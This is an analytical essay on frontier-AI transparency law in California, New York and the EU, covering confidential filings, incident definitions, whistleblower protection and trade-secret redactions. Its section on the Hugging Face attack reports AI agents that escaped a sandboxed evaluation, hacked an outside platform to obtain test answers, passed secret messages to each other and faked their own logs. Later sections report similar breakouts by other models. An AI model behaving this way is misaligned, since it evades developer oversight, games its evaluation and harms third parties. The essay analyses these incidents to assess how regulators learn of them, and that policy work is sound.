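A single test can illustrate the difference between the systems. Suppose a large developer gives its new model 300 questions about handling a dangerous virus. The model gets 62% right, a group of virologists gets 55%, and the developer's threshold for extra safeguards is 70%. The developer carries out the test under its framework, covers the risk in its documents for both jurisdictions, and has signed the Code. The table shows what the developer must disclose to each reader.

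| Part of the test | Public under California's law | Public under the EU Code | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | A summary | A high-level description, if publication is necessary | The full result |
| The 62% score and the virologists' 55% | No specific duty | No specific duty | Both figures, and how the developer scored the test |
| The questions | No duty | No duty | A description of the test and its tasks |
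| The model's answers | No duty | No duty | At least five random samples, and more on request |
| Outside evaluators | The extent of their involvement | No specific duty | Their available reports, and why the developer chose them |
| Reasons for removing material | An explanation, as far as the reason for redacting allows | No duty | Redactions only where national security law requires them |

In California, the developer could report that the model stayed below its threshold without mentioning that it outscored the virologists, as long as the omission didn't make the statement misleading. The AI Office would see the comparison and could ask why the threshold was so high. California's regulator is in a weaker position because SB 53 doesn't require a fuller confidential version of the transparency report for a released model. The state does get confidential summaries of risks from the developer's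 internal use of its models.

The EU clearly requires developers to disclose more to the regulator than California does, but it mostly requires less disclosure to the public, at least from large developers that California's law also covers. SB 53 requires those developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their test results by a deadline, whether or not anyone considers this necessary. CSET regards the Code's safety chapter as considerably more rigorous than existing industry practice, but criticises it for offering little transparency to outsiders and thereby reducing public scrutiny.

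In a few respects the EU asks for more on behalf of the public. A summary under the Code must describe the safeguards on the particular model, whereas California's explicit requirement to describe mitigations applies to the company-wide framework. The Code also covers more models, because the Act's threshold is lower, and more kinds of harm. Signatories must assess the risk of biological attacks whether or not a single incident could kill more than 50 people. They must also assess large-scale manipulation, which could include a model helping fraudsters deceive a million people separately, a case the state laws don't cover.

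The weakness of Measure 10.2 may make little practical difference for a company covered by both systems, since anyone in Europe can read what the company publishes under California's law. The weakness matters more for a company whose models exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. That company has no duty under SB 53, and if it hasn't signed the Code, it hasn't committed to publishing a safety summary in Europe either.

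### The duty of confidentiality on officials

Developers are more likely to hand over unredacted reports if they trust officials to keep them secret. Under Articles 53 and 55, the confidentiality rules of Article 78 apply to the documents that authorities obtain. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, these rules should ensure that everyone involved in applying the Act respects the confidentiality of the information they obtain and protects trade secrets and other confidential business information, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information.

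These rules restrict only the people who receive the information, so a developer remains free to publish its own Model Report. The Code lists a public link as one way of delivering the report to the AI Office. The arrangement therefore resembles trade secrecy more than classification. But if a developer doesn't publish the report, an official who notices that its public summary leaves out an alarming result can't post the full version online. The official would have to press the company to correct the summary or use the AI Office's formal powers, which now include running its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

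A critic writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because they can claim trade secrecy with little evidence while regulators must meet a high standard before disclosing anything. The criticism applies more to what the public can learn from Model Reports than to what the AI Office can read in them, at least for signatories, who have agreed not to redact the reports on commercial grounds. The same recital lists the effective implementation of the Act among the interests to protect, so an official might argue that some disclosure serves that purpose, but a cautious one would probably disclose nothing.

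### What the Act leaves out: research, defence and national security

Some uses of AI fall outside the Act, and even the AI Office may have no right to information about them. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The duties can still apply to internal use if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A model that a company uses only to speed up its own research might meet neither condition. Signatories have gone further than the Act by promising to assess risks during development too.

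The Act also doesn't apply to AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a private company runs them. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act does cover a system that a company offers to both a defence ministry and hospitals, and the company must comply. The ministry's military use remains exempt, even if the system began as a civilian product.

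The exclusion applies to AI *systems*, while Articles 53 and 55 regulate the *models* inside them. A developer that sells a model commercially therefore can't escape its duties by also supplying the model to an army. Its duties are less clear if it makes a special version for the army that refuses fewer requests. A Model Report should cover versions on the market or in use, which might include the army's. But the developer could argue that this version exists only within an excluded system, and national security law might require it to redact the details anyway.

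The scope of the national security exception is uncertain. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the exception covers only purely governmental activity, but the AI Act also exempts private companies' national security work. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Act therefore conflicts with the court's case law, and that a future judgment could narrow its exemption. National security is also hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. Terrorism can fall under either, and a system that an intelligence agency shares with the police for ordinary law enforcement loses its exemption.

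Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies would find it profitable to build separate systems just to avoid the Act. That is plausible for a company starting from nothing. But a frontier developer can adapt an existing model for a small fraction of what it cost to train, so a defence-only version may be worth making for reasons unrelated to avoiding regulation.

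## Reports that only governments see

California and New York require two kinds of confidential report, both narrower than the detailed report on each released model that the EU's AI Office collects from the companies that signed its code. Large frontier developers must submit summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Both kinds of report go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and, once the RAISE Act takes effect, will go to the new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York.

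### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company may use a new model for its own software work or research long before any customer can use it. Under both laws, a large developer that assesses the catastrophic risk from such use must send the state a summary, by default every three months. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. In New York, it needs the office's approval to change the schedule. If a company wanted to file once a year, New York could refuse, while California would presumably have to argue that a yearly schedule was unreasonable.

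The duty covers "any assessment", but neither law sets a minimum for what a developer must assess, so a company that assesses nothing has nothing to summarise. A company must still follow what its own framework promises about internal use, but this only somewhat limits its freedom to avoid assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies have an incentive to assess less rigorously, or not at all, when a reporting duty depends on an assessment with no required minimum.

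An earlier version of SB 53 would have made more of this public. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists an amendment that removed risk assessments of internally used models from what developers had to publish, leaving only the confidential summaries.

### Who can read the filings

The scheme's official page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where developers submit both kinds of filing and the public can report incidents.

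Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". New York's office must take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict them to staff "authorized to know". California's test, which uses a phrase from the handling of classified information, depends on whether a person's work requires the summary, so Cal OES should refuse a senior official who is only curious. New York's test depends on whether the person has permission, and the act doesn't specify the grounds for giving it. The two rules would have the same effect if New York's office authorised only people who need the information, but it could authorise its whole staff without obviously breaking the rule.

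Neither law sets the same limit for incident reports in general, although a report on an incident during internal use might fall under it. Both kinds of filing are exempt from public-records law, so a journalist can't get even a redacted copy from the state. The exemptions don't stop a developer from publishing its own filing.

New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers assessments of internal use submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature apparently intended, though a requester could argue that the assessments aren't exempt.

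The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason while an incident is under way, but the exemption has no end date, and the reason is weaker three years later, after the developer has fixed the flaw.

Governments can pass some of the material to each other. Cal OES and the state's attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The act permits this sharing but does not require it, although CalMatters (2025) says it will happen. The list of what they may send does not include the internal-use summaries. In New York, the office may send both kinds of filing to other government bodies and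 must consider sending them to the attorney general.

Arnold and Llerena find restrictions like California's confusing. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information about national security, but the federal government, which would have to act on that information, may never see it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident identically, and so does Illinois, according to Arnold and Llerena. The term covers four kinds of event:

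- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

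Every category except deception requires actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, these laws would not require the developer to report it. The San Francisco Public Press reports that an earlier version of SB 53 did require developers to report such thefts. The Assembly's analysis confirms that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

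Arnold and Llerena object that a state has little need for a confidential report to learn of a disaster that has killed 50 people. The reports would be most useful when something has gone wrong but hasn't yet hurt anyone, and the laws mostly don't require them in those cases.

#### Deadlines and contents

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a company has good grounds for suspicion on 4 June and confirms the incident on 10 June, its New York report is due on 7 June, before it is certain. Its California report is due on 25 June if "discovering" means confirming, or on 19 June if a well-founded suspicion is enough.

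Both states set a 24-hour deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That warning goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police, so Cal OES may not be the first agency to learn of the incident.

The required report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Neither law requires the developer to explain how it detected the incident, how long that took, what safeguards were in place or whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials need these details to judge how serious an incident was and should have investigative powers to obtain them.

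If federal rules on incident reporting become at least as strict as the state rules, California and New York may each let developers follow the federal rules instead. New York would still receive a copy of each federal report, but California's law doesn't require one.

### The annual totals

Outsiders will get an annual summary instead of the reports themselves. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce one every year with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, and send it to the legislature and the governor. New York's first is due a year later. As of December 2026, California doesn't seem to have released its first summary early, and Cal OES's page on the act had none in August.

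Such a report will be difficult to anonymise because the law covers so few companies. Brookings estimated that SB 53 applies to about five to eight, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers from public information in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. If Cal OES reported one loss-of-control incident that injured someone, readers might well guess whose model it was. The office may respond by giving less detail, particularly since it must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

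California's annual report covers only incidents, so the public learns nothing about the internal-use summaries from it. New York's office may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which might include general lessons from the summaries. It can also recommend changes to the act.

### The Hugging Face attack

The definition had its first serious test in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from agents built on its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing how good the models were at hacking, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to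 find the answers to the test.

The categories that require harm clearly didn't apply, since the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial damage. The only remaining category was deception of the developer, which has several elements.

*Deceptive techniques.* In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions to pass its test with stolen answers. But they noted that the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide this. More evidence came in late August from METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like a clear case of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

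The law's exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking in a confined setting. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion.

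An earlier case reported by KQED fits the exclusion better. In April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off environment and get a message out, and it did. But the model then reached the wider internet, which went beyond the request, so the exclusion might not cover everything it did.

Arnold and Llerena think *materially increased catastrophic risk* is the hardest element to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible damage, and that this attack was a long way from mass casualties. But the statute requires increased risk, not harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists evading the developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, and the agents did both. Someone would still have to show that such conduct could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or serious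 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, which a break-in at a software platform doesn't show by itself.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR published its findings about the logs, but Cal OES doesn't appear to have changed its position. It later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. No court has considered the question, and a developer that wants to avoid reporting an incident could now cite the state's reading.

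Even a stricter reading wouldn't have informed the public, because OpenAI would only have had to send Cal OES a few sentences in confidence within 15 days. It probably told the public more in its voluntary account than it would have had to tell the state. KQED also notes that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

The drawback of a voluntary account is that the company decides what it covers. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but it limited METR and Redwood Research, the other outside investigator, to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem.

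### Other incidents, and how the public heard of them

Similar cases soon followed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and broken into three outside organisations. Meta also publicised unauthorised access by its systems. Reuters then tied OpenAI to a May incident that the company hadn't disclosed, when autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

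The table applies the definition to three of the cases. Outsiders know too little about two of them to judge whether a model deceived its developer.

| Case | Death, injury or catastrophic harm | Deception of the developer | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | No | Probably | Disputed; Cal OES found the reporting threshold not met | The victim, then the developer |
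| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | None reported | Unclear | Unclear | The developer |
| German website (agents tied to OpenAI) | None reported | Unclear | Unclear | The press |

The last column doesn't list a legal duty to report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker monitoring, OpenAI might have been the only party that knew. KQED adds that other developers' silence doesn't mean they have had no similar incidents.

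Confidential reporting also makes it hard to know whether companies obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't see whether any reports exist, and if none do, it could be because no incident qualified or because a company kept quiet about one.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for the attacks, CalMatters reported in November. The suit might make public internal records that no disclosure law covers, as litigation against the tobacco companies did.

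#### Proposals to widen the definition

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget reports that OpenAI wants the law to require companies to monitor models during training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack but not an escape that stayed inside the developer's own network. The wording Engadget quotes requires companies to monitor for such incidents but doesn't mention reporting them.

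Newsom went further in an order of 18 September, asking for recommendations on extending the definition to loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). In November the resulting panel proposed wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, CalMatters reports. The new deadline would be shorter than New York's, but neither proposal is law.

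A wider definition and a shorter deadline may conflict, because companies would have to report more events, many of them ambiguous, while their engineers were still trying to contain them. Arnold and Llerena suggest a slower timetable for many incidents, even ones like the Hugging Face breach, with a simple notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the problem. They would make reporting depend on how much the government or the public is likely to learn from an event, so an unexpected capability or a security failure could qualify even if no one was injured. That seems a better test than the present one, though someone would need the power to write rules that make it precise.

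### Models that a company never releases

The unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the laws' public reporting requirements. A model can break into another company's systems before its developer has to publish a report about it. A transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, and internal use doesn't count as deployment. The EU's Model Reports are similarly due when a model goes on the market.

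The gap is wider if a model is never released. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Neither state law requires a transparency report on the model unless OpenAI deploys it. If the tests had gone well, the public would have received a summary of the results, but it learned of the problem through the press instead.

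Even the state might learn little about a model whose release is cancelled. OpenAI must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use*, but a company tests a model before release largely to find out what customers might do with it. If it cancels the release, it could argue that those tests concerned deployment and belong in a transparency report that is no longer due. That argument would be weaker in this case than for, say, a test of how well a model helps strangers make a pathogen, because tests of whether a model stays within its authorised scope also bear on internal use. Staff who keep using a shelved model for research can also create the risks that the summaries are meant to cover.

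Companies have reasons to keep quiet about unreleased models, since a public report could reveal a product months early or describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed. But Arnold and Llerena argue that developers will often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get, and that the difference between internal and public models may grow. They favour periodic reports that cover unreleased models and don't depend on a release date. California's quarterly summaries already provide the schedule for this, but they have no minimum standard for their contents and no public version.

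### Whistleblowers

A government can also learn from employees what a company hasn't reported. SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a *covered employee*, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an employee may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53.

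The chapter protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, the public, and Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the companies' incident reports. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even in an emergency. Whistleblowers' reports are also exempt from public-records law. From 2027, the attorney general will publish only anonymised totals in an annual report to the legislature and the governor.

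A large developer must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates and inform its officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report. LawAI warns that a company may be able to work out who made a report, especially if few people can use the channel.

Tech Policy Press calls the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow", while LawAI finds it unclear. It might cover only the team that studies catastrophic risk, or everyone who works on information security, since the new chapter, unlike the reporting rules, counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident even if it only damages property. A court may have to decide, and an employee can't know in advance how it will rule.

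The reply to this criticism is that an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection, and its new duties give employees more violations to report. Suppose a sales engineer learns that her company told the public an outside laboratory had tested its model when none had. She isn't a covered employee, but section 1102.5 should protect her if she tells the attorney general. Now suppose the company has followed its framework and told the truth, but she believes its next model could help someone cause an epidemic. No one has broken a law, so section 1102.5 doesn't protect her, and only a covered employee could safely report the danger.

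The narrow definition of an incident weakens this protection as well. On Cal OES's reading, OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack, so an employee who told the state about it couldn't claim that the company had violated the law by not reporting it. A covered employee would instead have had to show reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a danger that met the high threshold for catastrophic risk.

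Contractors generally have neither protection. Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered them, and the Assembly's analysis lists their removal among the amendments. Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so some of the people most likely to notice a problem have the least protection. The panel that reported to Newsom in November recommended covering contractors and former employees.

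An employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong position in court. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask for an injunction and her lawyers' fees. Tech Policy Press criticises SB 53 for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, while LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages, which might come through the older law. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's other rules.

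New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, but LawAI describes the state's general whistleblower law as broader than California's, so the omission may matter less than it seems. The general law covers contractors and dangers that break no law, and it can apply when only one person is at risk. A contractor testing models in New York may therefore be safer speaking up than one in San Francisco.

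## Redactions for trade secrets

California and New York let developers redact the frameworks and transparency reports they publish. This permission doesn't cover their confidential filings. Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, infers that a developer must send Cal OES its summaries of internal risk unredacted, even if they contain trade secrets. Developers redact the published documents themselves, and neither state has a procedure for checking the redactions.

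### What the rule requires

The two acts have almost identically worded redaction rules. A developer may redact what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, it must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for redacting allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

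In a typical notice, a company might explain that it removed two paragraphs about how it tests its safeguards because rivals could copy the method. But if the method's existence were itself a valuable secret, the company could write only that it had removed a trade secret, so readers would learn less about what was missing.

On a natural reading, "necessary" means that a developer can't remove a page if removing one sentence would protect the secret, or remove a sentence that it could safely reword. But the developer applies this test itself. Neither act requires it to submit its redactions to an official or gives the public a way to challenge them. The acts also don't specify who may ask for the unredacted text or when the five years begin.

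The state could still sue. A framework full of unnecessary redactions is arguably not a "compliant document", so a large developer that published one would risk a penalty, and the unredacted text it retained would be useful evidence. But the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue after reading only the redacted version, and would presumably have to prove that the redactions were unnecessary.

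The rule protects only the developer's own trade secrets, which also makes it awkward for developers that hold other companies' secrets. For example, a biology company might lend a developer a set of test questions under a confidentiality agreement. Martinez points out that the developer could argue that it must redact the questions to comply with trade secret law or state contract law, but it can't be sure that this argument is enough. It may breach the agreement by redacting too little or face a penalty for redacting too much. Martinez advises companies to rewrite their agreements to allow for the new disclosures.

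### Why almost any internal fact can qualify

Model weights and training methods are obvious trade secrets, since much of their value depends on competitors not having them. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, Lawfare, 2025) adds computing power, system prompts, research ideas, business strategy and new uses of methods familiar in other industries. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability might qualify.

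Knowledge of what doesn't work might also qualify as a trade secret. If a company spent six months on a safeguard that users could easily defeat, a rival that learned of the failure would save that time. The public would also have a strong interest in knowing about the failure, particularly if other companies still relied on the same safeguard.

Safety tests can qualify as trade secrets for similar reasons. Procedures and techniques are standard examples, and a company that can test a model in two days instead of six weeks can release it sooner. Martinez notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has suggested that developers keep proprietary datasets for safety tests private.

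Under this definition, a bad test result isn't a trade secret just because it would embarrass the company or scare off customers. The company would have to argue that competitors could use the result, perhaps because it reveals how capable the model is. That argument is weaker once the model is on sale, since competitors can then test it themselves. Still, Hattingh is right that a company will often have at least an arguable claim. He notes that businesses have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures, and algorithms that courts used in sentencing.

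### Hattingh's objections and the enacted laws

Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, wrote about bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. His article appeared on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53 and about six months before New York rewrote the RAISE Act, so his objections need checking against the texts that became law.

Hattingh argues that legitimate redactions could make a framework useless. If a developer's testing procedure is a genuine trade secret, the developer may remove the whole description, even if readers then can't judge the model's risks. This objection still applies, because neither act requires that the document make sense after redaction or that the public's interest be weighed against the developer's. But the bills Hattingh describes called for specific details of tests and their results, whereas the enacted laws require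 only a framework and some summaries, so developers now have less sensitive material to redact.

Hattingh also worries that doubtful claims will go untested, since a company has every reason to assume its information qualifies as a trade secret until someone disputes it. He says the bills allow any redaction that developers "consider necessary". The enacted wording is better because it requires the redaction to actually be necessary, so a court could disagree with the company. This may not matter much in practice if no one brings a case.

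New York's enacted law gives the state less access to the unredacted text than the bill that Hattingh read. The bill let the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security request the full document. The enacted law contains no such right, although the new office may consider rules on sending frameworks to it. Neither California's bill nor its enacted law included such a right.

Hattingh's most important argument is that if lawmakers protect AI trade secrets without exception now, companies can later claim that they invested in reliance on that protection, and the Constitution may then require the state to pay them for removing it. Both acts protect trade secrets without exception, so he was right to worry, especially about California. Under New York's act, the new office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so a company there would find it harder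 to argue that it had never expected the rules to change.

### A public-interest limit and a power to contest

Hattingh proposes limiting what developers can redact. A developer couldn't withhold information as a trade secret if publishing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's protocols for managing them. It could still withhold the information on other grounds, such as public safety. Lawmakers could also list what developers may always withhold, such as model weights, and what they must always disclose, such as enough detail about a testing technique for readers to judge whether it is adequate.

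Some laws in other fields limit trade secret protection for health and safety information. California's Public Resources Code excludes certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks can require a company to disclose information that bears on public health even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal law on AI liability would let developers redact trade secrets only if the secrets were unrelated to the product's safety.

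The other change would let the state contest redactions. A developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general for review. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way of informing the public, and would then publish the revised document. The review could be optional or compulsory, and an independent body could do it instead of the attorney general.

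Under the federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking, a company may have to prove that its secret qualifies for protection. Under the chemical rules, members of the public can also petition for a challenge. These precedents show that such a system can work, but an AI testing method may be harder to assess than the identity of a chemical. An official would need to know what other laboratories already do and how much a reader could learn from a less detailed description. The attorney general would probably need technical staff or outside experts.

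Hattingh thinks the public-interest limit matters more than the review, because it would change what companies can reasonably expect even if officials rarely enforced it. He concedes that without a review, companies might keep making the same redactions.

### The case for secrecy, and the option of writing vaguely

Companies object that publication is irreversible. A competitor who reads about a method on a rival's website doesn't have to pay for the research behind it, and no court can make the method secret again. PhRMA (2026), the trade association for American drug manufacturers, made this argument to the Supreme Court about an Oregon law on drug prices, saying that publishing a company's confidential information destroys the value of the trade secrets in it. In *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, Morgan (2026) compares the effect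 to corporate espionage and adds that politicians like disclosure laws because companies bear most of the cost. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates against such rules.

Unlike SB 53, Oregon's law lets officials publish trade secrets when they decide that this serves the public interest. The drug companies' complaint is therefore more an argument for keeping SB 53's redaction rule as it is than a criticism of SB 53.

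The argument for redaction is also weaker for safety tests than for most other secrets. A company loses an advantage if a rival copies either its cheaper training method or its better test for dangerous capabilities, but copying the test may make the rival's models safer, while copying the training method may do little for public safety. But companies might invest less in inventing such tests if they had to give them away. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

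A developer that wants to protect a method can also avoid the redaction rule by describing the method so generally that there is nothing to remove. Unlike a vague description, a redaction shows readers that something is missing and requires the company to give a reason. Hattingh acknowledges that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include in a framework and how to phrase it, and sees this as one reason his public-interest limit wouldn't burden them too much. But this freedom also makes the limit easier to evade. Stricter rules on redaction could encourage vaguer writing unless lawmakers also specified what a description must contain. New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" may help.

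### A weapons test that rivals could copy

Suppose a developer normally runs a six-week trial with volunteers to measure whether its models can help make a biological weapon. Its researchers then invent a test that takes two days. The idea is so simple that any competitor who heard it could build a version within a week. When the researchers tried the new test on ten older models, it agreed with the volunteer trial on nine but missed a dangerous capability in the tenth. The developer now uses only the new test, and its latest model has passed.

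The table compares what the developer could withhold under the present rule and under Hattingh's public-interest limit.

| Information | Present rule | With Hattingh's limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's result | The developer must publish a summary | The same |
| The idea behind the test | The developer may redact it as a trade secret | The developer may redact it only if the public can be reasonably informed without it |
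| The nine matches and one miss | The developer may leave them out, or try to redact them as a trade secret | The developer may not redact them if readers need them to judge the test |
| The test questions | The developer may redact them if they would help someone build a weapon | The same |

Under the present rule, the public might learn only that the model stayed below the threshold on a confidential rapid test. That statement could be accurate and still leave readers with no idea how much to trust the result. The test's miss matters most here because it shows that a dangerous model can pass.

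Under Hattingh's limit, the developer might be able to keep its idea secret if it published the comparison with the volunteer trial. Readers would know that the test had failed once in ten attempts, but not how the test worked. If they couldn't understand that failure without the idea, the developer would have to publish the idea too, and competitors could copy it.

This solution has a gap, because Hattingh's draft clause restricts redactions and wouldn't clearly apply to a comparison the developer never included in the document. His review procedure might help, since an attorney general who objected to redacting the idea could accept the comparison instead. But if a developer described its method as "rapid internal testing", there would be no redaction to object to.

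### When forced disclosure is a taking

The Fifth Amendment prohibits the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, some of it under an assurance that the agency would keep it secret. A later law allowed the agency to publish such data to protect health or the environment.

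The result depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data (in legal terms, its "reasonable investment-backed expectation"). Publishing data it submitted under the earlier assurance would be a taking, but publishing data it submitted after the new law would not, because by then the company knew that the agency might disclose it. As Hattingh notes, a disclosure law that causes a taking may still be valid if the owner can seek compensation.

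*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) extended this protection. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report their products' ingredients and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. The state had never promised to keep the ingredients secret, but the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down the law, finding that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally allowed it.

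More recently, the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) was less favourable to companies. PhRMA argued that publishing a trade secret under the public-interest exception in the Oregon drug law would always be a taking. The court disagreed after considering three factors, which FindLaw lists as the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action. Judge Bea, who dissented on another issue, agreed with this result because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained such an exception, so companies couldn't reasonably expect absolute protection. The ruling doesn't prevent a company from challenging the publication of a particular secret.

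The Oregon decision supports Hattingh's advice to write the exception into the law early. Suppose California waits until 2028 to stop developers from redacting their testing methods. A developer that invented a method in 2026 could point out that SB 53 let it keep the method secret at the time, and ask for compensation. It would have a much weaker claim for a method invented in 2029. Each year of delay would add to the secrets that California might have to pay for.

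The developer's claim might fail even for the older method. Monsanto had handed over its data in return for an assurance of confidentiality, whereas SB 53 only lets a developer leave information out of its own document. The claim would be more like Philip Morris's, but the First Circuit's decision in that case doesn't bind courts in California or New York.

One argument for leaving the redaction rule alone is that it reduces the state's exposure to takings claims. Sokhansanj (2026) makes this point in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calling the rule a "safety valve." A developer has little basis to claim that SB 53 forces it to reveal a trade secret if it may redact that secret. Hattingh's limit would let the public see more, but the state would have to defend more lawsuits.

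### When a disclosure law compels speech

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. A redaction rule doesn't remove this problem, because a company may object to writing a safety framework at all. How closely a court examines the duty depends on the kind of speech that the law compels:

- *Strict scrutiny* generally applies if the speech isn't commercial. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail.
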